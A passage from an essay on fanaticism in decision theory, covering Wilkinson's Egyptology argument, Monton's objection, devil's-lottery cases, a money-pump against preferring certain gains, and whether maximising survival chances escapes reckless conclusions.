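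Wilkinson also argues that denying fanaticism makes our choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. On a view that caps the value of the whole world, whether we should take a gamble to help people today may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, even though nothing we do will affect them. We might need to study Egyptology to decide. This seems absurd for moral choices, but less so for choices about a single life, because a person might reasonably care how much she has already had.

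The philosopher Bradley Monton had argued that people live only once, so they will never face enough long shots for the rare successes to make up for the failures. Wilkinson thinks this looks like a good reason to reject fanaticism when a person is deciding for herself, and he accepts that his case is weaker there. But he replies that morality is different, because many people are making choices, and over enough of them the successes will make up for the failures.

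He could therefore advise you to refuse the devil's last ticket without abandoning his view. He also leaves the doctor's choice open. He imagined infinitely many happy minds instead of one endless life so that his argument would not depend on whether a single life can add only a limited amount to the world's value, as some people think.

A theory that adds up everyone's years cannot use this distinction, because it treats a year as equally good whoever lives it. In any case, the long shots are likely to produce a survivor only if enough people take them. About 5 × 10^21 people would have to trade with the devil for one of them, on average, to survive. The survivor's 10^50,000 years would far exceed the years all the others lost, but this is the doctor's choice again, between one very long life and a great many ordinary ones.

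Philosophers are still looking for a middle position. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) defends the common-sense view against recent arguments for fanaticism. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite.

Always preferring a certain gain to a tiny chance of a much larger one fails in a simple case. Suppose you hold that one more year for certain is always better than an extra one-in-a-million chance of any longer life. A lottery has a million tickets, each equally likely to win, and you will live for a million years whichever one wins. Someone offers you an extra year whatever happens if you give up a million years in the event that ticket 1 wins. By your rule, this is an improvement. He then makes the same offer for each of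 the other tickets, and you accept every time. Whichever ticket wins, you have now gained a million years and lost a million years, so you are back where you started, after a million trades that you thought were improvements.

A person may have to act on a reckless theory even if she doesn't believe it. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which theory of value is true and weighs theories by their probability, as she does other risks. If she gives even a 1 per cent chance to a theory on which years add up without limit, that theory will determine what she should do whenever enough years are at stake. They suggest that this may be an objection to treating moral uncertainty like other uncertainty.

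### Maximising the chance of survival

A theory that values years of survival can consistently recommend the devil's last ticket, which has the highest expected number of them. But that number is an average over possible outcomes, and the holder will live only one of them. She gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. If she valued survival because she did not want to die, following the theory no longer serves the wish that made it attractive.

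A defender of survival might therefore tell her to maximise her chance of staying alive instead of her expected years. She would then keep God's ticket, since it is the only one that is sure to get her through the night. But she would also refuse a 99.9 per cent chance of a million years. By the same rule, the dying patient should refuse the operation, because without it she will certainly be alive tomorrow.

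The advice depends on the date she is trying to reach. If it is tomorrow, she should not risk dying tonight for any number of later years. If it is 80 years away, she should give up a certain 79 years for a 1 per cent chance of 80, even though she will then probably die tonight. If it is 10^50,000 years away, she should make all the devil's trades. If she wants the best chance of living forever, she is as obsessed with infinity as the reckless person.

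She could avoid picking a date by adding up her chances of being alive in each future year. But that sum equals her expected years of life, so she would again accept every trade. To stop trading sooner, she would have to give later years less weight.
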